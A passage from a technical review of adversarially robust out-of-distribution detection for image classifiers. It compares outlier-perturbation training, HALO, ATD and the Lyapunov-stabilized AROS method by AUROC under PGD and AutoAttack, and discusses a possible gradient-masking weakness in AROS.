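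However, outliers alone gave almost no protection under attack. Perturbing them as well as the familiar images raised AUROC from 78.4% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 53.8% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, but the gains are probably too large to be due to chance.

At 8/255, the evidence for perturbing outliers is weaker. In the table from the 2022 re-evaluation, adding unperturbed outliers to PGD training improved all four AUROCs. Perturbing those outliers then raised AUROC by 6 points without an attack and by 12 points when the familiar images were attacked. It added only 1.1 points when the OOD images were attacked, where it should help most, and 0.2 points when both sets were attacked. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, except that the two small gains became slight losses. At 4/255, perturbing the outliers lowered AUROC from 51.4% to 37.3% when both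 sets were attacked.

A possible reason is the conflict in the two-dimensional example, which gets worse as the radius grows. Other training choices may ease this conflict. With the TRADES loss, *HALO* found that adding perturbed outliers raised AUROC under the double attack from 46.3% to 58.8%, even without the helper. Its published ablation doesn't include a version with unperturbed outliers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing them.

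Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ATD's discriminator with and without perturbations on the same robust features. AUROC without an attack was about the same, at 94.3% and 94.7%. Under the double attack, it was 69.3% with perturbations and 51.1% without. Replacing the robust features with those of an ordinary classifier reduced AUROC under the double attack to 2.9%, so the robust features mattered even more than perturbing the discriminator's inputs.

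### AROS and stabilized features

AROS (adversarially robust OOD detection through stability) uses PGD only on in-distribution images. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, start with an adversarially trained classifier and fit a Gaussian to the features of each class. They then sample artificial outliers from the low-probability regions of these Gaussians, so the method needs no outlier images.

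A further network treats each list of features as the starting state z of a system that changes over time according to

dz/dt = h(z).

Training shapes h so that familiar images and artificial outliers both lie near stable equilibria, states to which the system returns after a small disturbance. In one dimension, dz/dt = −(z − z*) has this property, because the distance from z* after time t is e^−t times its starting value. After 5 units of time, the length AROS uses, a disturbance of 0.1 would shrink to 0.0007. In many dimensions, an equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of h has a negative real part there. AROS encourages this with a penalty that pushes each diagonal entry to be negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. A final layer separates the equilibria of familiar images from those of outliers.

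AROS's reported robustness is far higher than HALO's. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, AROS had an AUROC of 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% under a 1,000-step double attack at 8/255. In the same tests, ATD scored 82.0% and 37.1%, and ALOE 78.8% and 16.1%. With ImageNet as the familiar set and Textures as the OOD set, AROS scored 78.3% without an attack and 69.2% under a double attack at 4/255.

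In the ablation, the stability loss had the largest effect. Replacing it with an ordinary classification loss cut AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 17.6%. The source of the outliers mattered much less. Replacing the artificial outliers with random noise in feature space gave 76.5%, and adding features from food photographs gave 81.6%.

One ablation result is a reason for caution about AROS's reported robustness. With features from an ordinarily trained classifier, AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% under attack, while ATD fell to 2.9% with ordinary features, though on other test sets. Small attacks can change such features drastically, and the later stages of AROS receive no other input, so it is hard to see how they could correct for the change. The attacks on AROS may have missed some harmful perturbations, because a system that pulls nearby states together also shrinks the gradients that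 PGD follows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that several earlier defences had seemed robust only because their gradients were useless to an attacker.

Mirzaei and Mathis also ran stronger checks on AROS, and AUROC was 78.9% under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, and 76.4% under an adaptive version. These results count against the suspicion, but Mirzaei and Mathis were testing their own method. An attack designed around the stabilizing stage would be a more convincing test.

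They also measured detection on corrupted images, applying the same corruption to familiar CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 ones. Averaged over the 15 standard corruptions, AUROC was 81.8% for AROS, 73.7% for ATD and 71.5% for ALOE. Four detectors without adversarial training scored between 68.1% and 74.9%, so ATD and ALOE gained no clear advantage from perturbing outliers. Both were especially weak on fog and contrast changes, with AUROCs between 54% and 60%, but so were two of the four detectors without adversarial training. AROS scored 84.0% on fog and 83.3% on contrast.
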